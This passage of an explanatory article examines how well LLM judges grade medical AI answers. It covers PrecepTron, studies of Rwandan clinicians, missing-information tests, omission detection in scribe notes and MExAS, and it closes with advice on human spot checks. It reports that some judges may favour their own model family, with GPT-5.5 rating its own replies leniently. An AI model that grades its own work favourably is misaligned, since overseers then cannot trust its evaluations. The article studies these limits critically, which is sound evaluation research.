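Buckley and colleagues built their own judge model, PrecepTron, by further training Qwen3-32B, an open model small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware. They used physicians' scores from only 2 to 46 cases per task. The model's agreement with the physicians rose on all five tasks, including from 82% to 92% on the journal cases and from 46% to 61% on explaining a diagnosis. Adding five graded examples to the instructions, or using software to improve the instructions' wording, didn't help consistently.

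Reaching "physician-level" agreement is a little easier than it sounds. Buckley and colleagues compared each judge with the physicians' settled or average score where one existed, but compared the physicians with one another, which involves two people's random errors instead of one. Counting scores within one point as agreement also makes the standard easier to meet. The Boston graders gave identical scores to only 54% of the lists, but their scores were within one point on 88%. In their grading, a one-point difference could turn a success into a failure.

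### Credit for forty words

Buckley and colleagues used PrecepTron to grade an experiment that would have taken physicians far too long to grade. They showed GPT-5 only the opening of each of 50 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, published after its training data ended, then gradually revealed more. They revealed the text in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Fifty tokens are about 40 words, and a typical case has about 1,080.

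Given 50 tokens or fewer, GPT-5 earned credit on 42% of cases when the right diagnosis could appear anywhere in a list of ten. This fell to 14% when only the top three counted and 12% when only the first did, so most of the credit came from allowing ten guesses.

In one of the successes, GPT-5 was given only the words "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this". Its first suggestion, an inflammation of the brain that can accompany an ovarian tumour, was correct. Nothing in those words points to the disease. The answer may reflect which diseases young women tend to have in teaching cases, which is no help in diagnosing an ordinary patient.

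Another case graded as a success looks like a grading error. A 70-year-old woman had a racing heart and fatigue, and the published diagnosis was an abnormal passage between her esophagus and the sac around her heart, a complication of an earlier heart procedure. GPT-5 listed an overactive thyroid with an irregular heartbeat first, then two other rhythm disorders. PrecepTron gave this list full marks. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgment and suggest that PrecepTron may be lenient because the physician whose grades it copied was lenient. But doctors who acted on the list could have treated her heartbeat and missed the passage.

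The rubrics also contributed to GPT-5's high scores. On the task of explaining a diagnosis, it earned at least 80% of the points from 50 tokens or fewer in all four test cases, although in three of them its top three suggestions didn't include the right disease. The rubric gives points for well-organised reasoning, so even a flawless judge would have given GPT-5 a high score.

### Judging without a doctor's answer

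The AI judges in Johannesburg had the panel's diagnosis. A model given only general criteria, such as "aligns with medical consensus", has to infer what good medical care is, and it performs worse.

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges with six Rwandan clinicians. Both groups graded answers to community health workers' questions on 11 criteria, each from 1 to 5. A judge counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching them on four of the 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight.

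Combining the judges raised the number of criteria on which they matched the clinicians to five at best. That overstates the agreement, because the team set each judge's weight by fitting the combined result to the same clinicians' scores. With equal weights, the combined judges matched the clinicians on only one criterion.

The judges did worst on demographic bias, meaning bias related to age, sex, ethnicity or social position. The clinicians saw some of this bias in the answers, but the judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score.

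These results contradict the Johannesburg study less than they seem to. The Johannesburg jury would have failed the 0.2-point test on all four of its measures before calibration, and the Rwandan judges might have passed more often if their scores had been calibrated. But calibration couldn't have fixed the scores for demographic bias. The method preserves the order of a judge's scores, and if a judge gives everything a 5, there is no order, so the method can only replace every 5 with the same lower number.

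The clinicians were also an imperfect standard. They had three to five years of experience, discussed their scores until they were within a point of each other, and strongly favoured answers written by people. As judges, Gemini and Claude favoured longer answers much more than the clinicians did, despite instructions to ignore length.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested whether judges can recognise overconfidence. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and collected replies from four AI models. A good reply would notice that something was missing, ask about it or hedge. Four AI judges graded all 200 replies. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, graded 50 of them without seeing the AI judges' verdicts.

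All four judges approved 31 of those 50 replies. The stricter clinician accepted 74% of the 31, and the other accepted 84%. All four judges rejected six replies, and neither clinician accepted any of those six.

With only 31 replies, the 74% could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 88%. For comparison, Afrasyab's figures imply that the stricter clinician accepted 69% of the replies the more lenient one accepted. The judges' unanimous approval therefore predicted the stricter clinician's view about as well as a colleague's approval did. By that clinician's standard, the judges were still wrong on roughly one in four of the replies they unanimously approved, and a team that treats unanimity as certainty would never recheck them.

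The test was flawed because many of the messages broke off mid-word and some could still be answered after the cut. When Afrasyab kept only the replies to clinical questions that had lost important information, the judges were even more lenient relative to the clinicians.

### Facts that are missing

LLM judges may be especially poor at detecting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied notes of the kind that AI scribes write from recorded consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed in a single fact, then had judges score each note against the transcript. When the flawed note had an added or altered fact, judges scored it below the sound one 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the judge's design. When the flawed note was missing a fact, they scored it lower 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

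Rewording the instructions or taking several votes didn't solve the problem. The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

In Rwanda, by contrast, Williams and colleagues found that the judges' average scores were closer to the clinicians' for omitted information than for irrelevant information. But a judge can match the clinicians' average and still miss an omission that matters. Fox and colleagues' result is more relevant to safety because they knew exactly which fact was missing.

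### Flagging cases for doctors

An AI model's flag doesn't have to be right every time, since a doctor makes the decision. In Johannesburg, the panel was more likely to reject a ward diagnosis when the AI models' answers scored worse on safety against it. Those answers couldn't establish which diagnosis was right, but their disagreement with the ward was a useful sign that its diagnosis might be wrong. The AI audit of MedCalc-Bench used repeated disagreement in a similar way.

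Researchers can measure how many errors a flagging system misses only if they already know where the errors are. Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, built such a test from medical exam questions. They turned each question into a short patient note and gave about 4% of the notes a wrong answer. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 directed a team of smaller models to find the notes with errors. The models found 96.7% of those notes, but only 50.6% of the notes they flagged had an error.

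In 1,000 notes with 38 errors, that would mean about 73 flags, 37 of them correct, and one missed error. A doctor would read about 73 notes instead of 1,000, which would be well worth missing one error. Hospital records would be harder to check, because a wrong exam option conflicts with facts in the note, whereas the record of a misdiagnosed patient may contain no trace of the true disease.

### Letting a model set the answer

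In *MExAS*, a model also checked the reference answers themselves. A program inserted the answer sentences, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then audited every one. It rewrote 495 of the 7,876 notes and dropped another 545 because the question still had no possible answer. For MedErrBench, Ma and colleagues instead relied on annotations by clinical experts.

The audit was mainly meant to check that each inserted sentence answered its question. A model can do this well, and few teams could pay doctors to read nearly 8,000 notes. But a wrong answer in the original exam key could still carry over into the test. The auditor and one of the tested systems also came from the same company, which might have favoured that system. There is no sign of this, since OpenAI's models also found nearly all the errors.

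Fox and colleagues also had models list the facts in each transcript to build an answer key. On invented consultations whose writers had listed the facts beforehand, the models recovered 646 of 650. It was harder to judge how important each fact was. Two models without written guidance agreed poorly (kappa 0.18), while a different pair with a written rubric reached 0.66.

These results are encouraging for answers that are already in the text, but a diagnosis usually isn't. The Johannesburg jury and PrecepTron both relied on diagnoses that doctors had set or published, so their success doesn't show that a model could have set those diagnoses.

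### Why agreement can be circular

A judge trained to copy a panel also copies the panel's mistakes. If the Boston doctors had settled on the wrong diagnosis for one patient, a judge working from their answer would mark a correct AI diagnosis wrong and still agree perfectly with the doctors. PrecepTron reproduced the main findings of five published studies, so other researchers can now apply the same grading standard to new models. Buckley and colleagues point out that reproducing these findings doesn't test whether the original judgments were right.

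Adding more AI judges helps less than one would hope, because they tend to miss the same things. The three Johannesburg judges individually missed 5.3%, 7.4% and 3.2% of the dangerous answers. If their misses had been independent, at least two of them would have missed the same answer about 0.8% of the time:

$$0.053\times0.074+0.053\times0.032+0.074\times0.032-2\times(0.053\times0.074\times0.032)\approx0.008.$$

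At least two of the three judges missed the same answer in 5 of 95 cases (5.3%). Some of these shared misses may have occurred because all three lacked information, such as the patient's age, or because the panel made a mistake. A majority vote among the three would still have done no better than a typical single judge. In Rwanda, the AI judges agreed with one another more than the clinicians did (average kappa 0.53 against 0.32), but they agreed less with the clinicians (kappa 0.22).

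A judge may also favour answers from its own model family. Neither Rouillard and colleagues nor Buckley and colleagues found a systematic preference, but Afrasyab found some evidence of one. GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own replies overconfident, while the other three judges put the figure at 30%. Part of that gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient with every model. Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, in *Who Judges the Judge?*, found that judgments of French medical answers depended on which source had produced the answer. A team can avoid most of this risk by not letting a model be the only judge of its own answers.

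### What a random human check must cover

Doctors need to check a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, as well as those it flagged. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers and flags 100 as dangerous, and doctors confirm 60 of these. They know that 60% of the flags were right, but not how many dangerous answers the judge missed. If they also check 100 of the other 900 at random and find two dangerous ones, the judge probably missed about 18 and caught 60 of 78, or 77%. Even if they found none, the judge could still have missed about 27.

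The sample should include answers on which all the judges agreed, since shared mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed there. It should also cover each system in the test, each language and each main type of case, because a judge can be reliable on one and poor on another. In Rwanda, most of the judges differed more from the clinicians when grading in Kinyarwanda than in English.

The doctors should work from the full case file, which the second panels in Johannesburg didn't have, and record their own diagnosis before they see the reference answer or the judge's grade. Otherwise, they could confirm that the judge applied the reference answer correctly and never notice that the reference answer was wrong. They should also list what a good answer must mention before they read the answer being graded, because omissions are easy to overlook in a fluent answer. At least two doctors should review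 each case independently, so that the team can compare the judge's disagreements with the doctors to the doctors' disagreements with each other.

The team should check the judge on cases it did not use to train or calibrate it. Buckley and colleagues suggest starting with 50 to 100 graded answers, from poor to excellent, and keeping most of the cases for testing. They also warn that a judge validated on one team's task still needs validating on another's. It also needs validating again when the company behind it releases a new version.

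Such a check costs far less than having doctors grade everything. At the prices in the Rwandan study, the most expensive AI judge would grade 3,000 English answers for about $350. Clinicians would charge about $27,500 for all of them, or $2,750 for a random 300.
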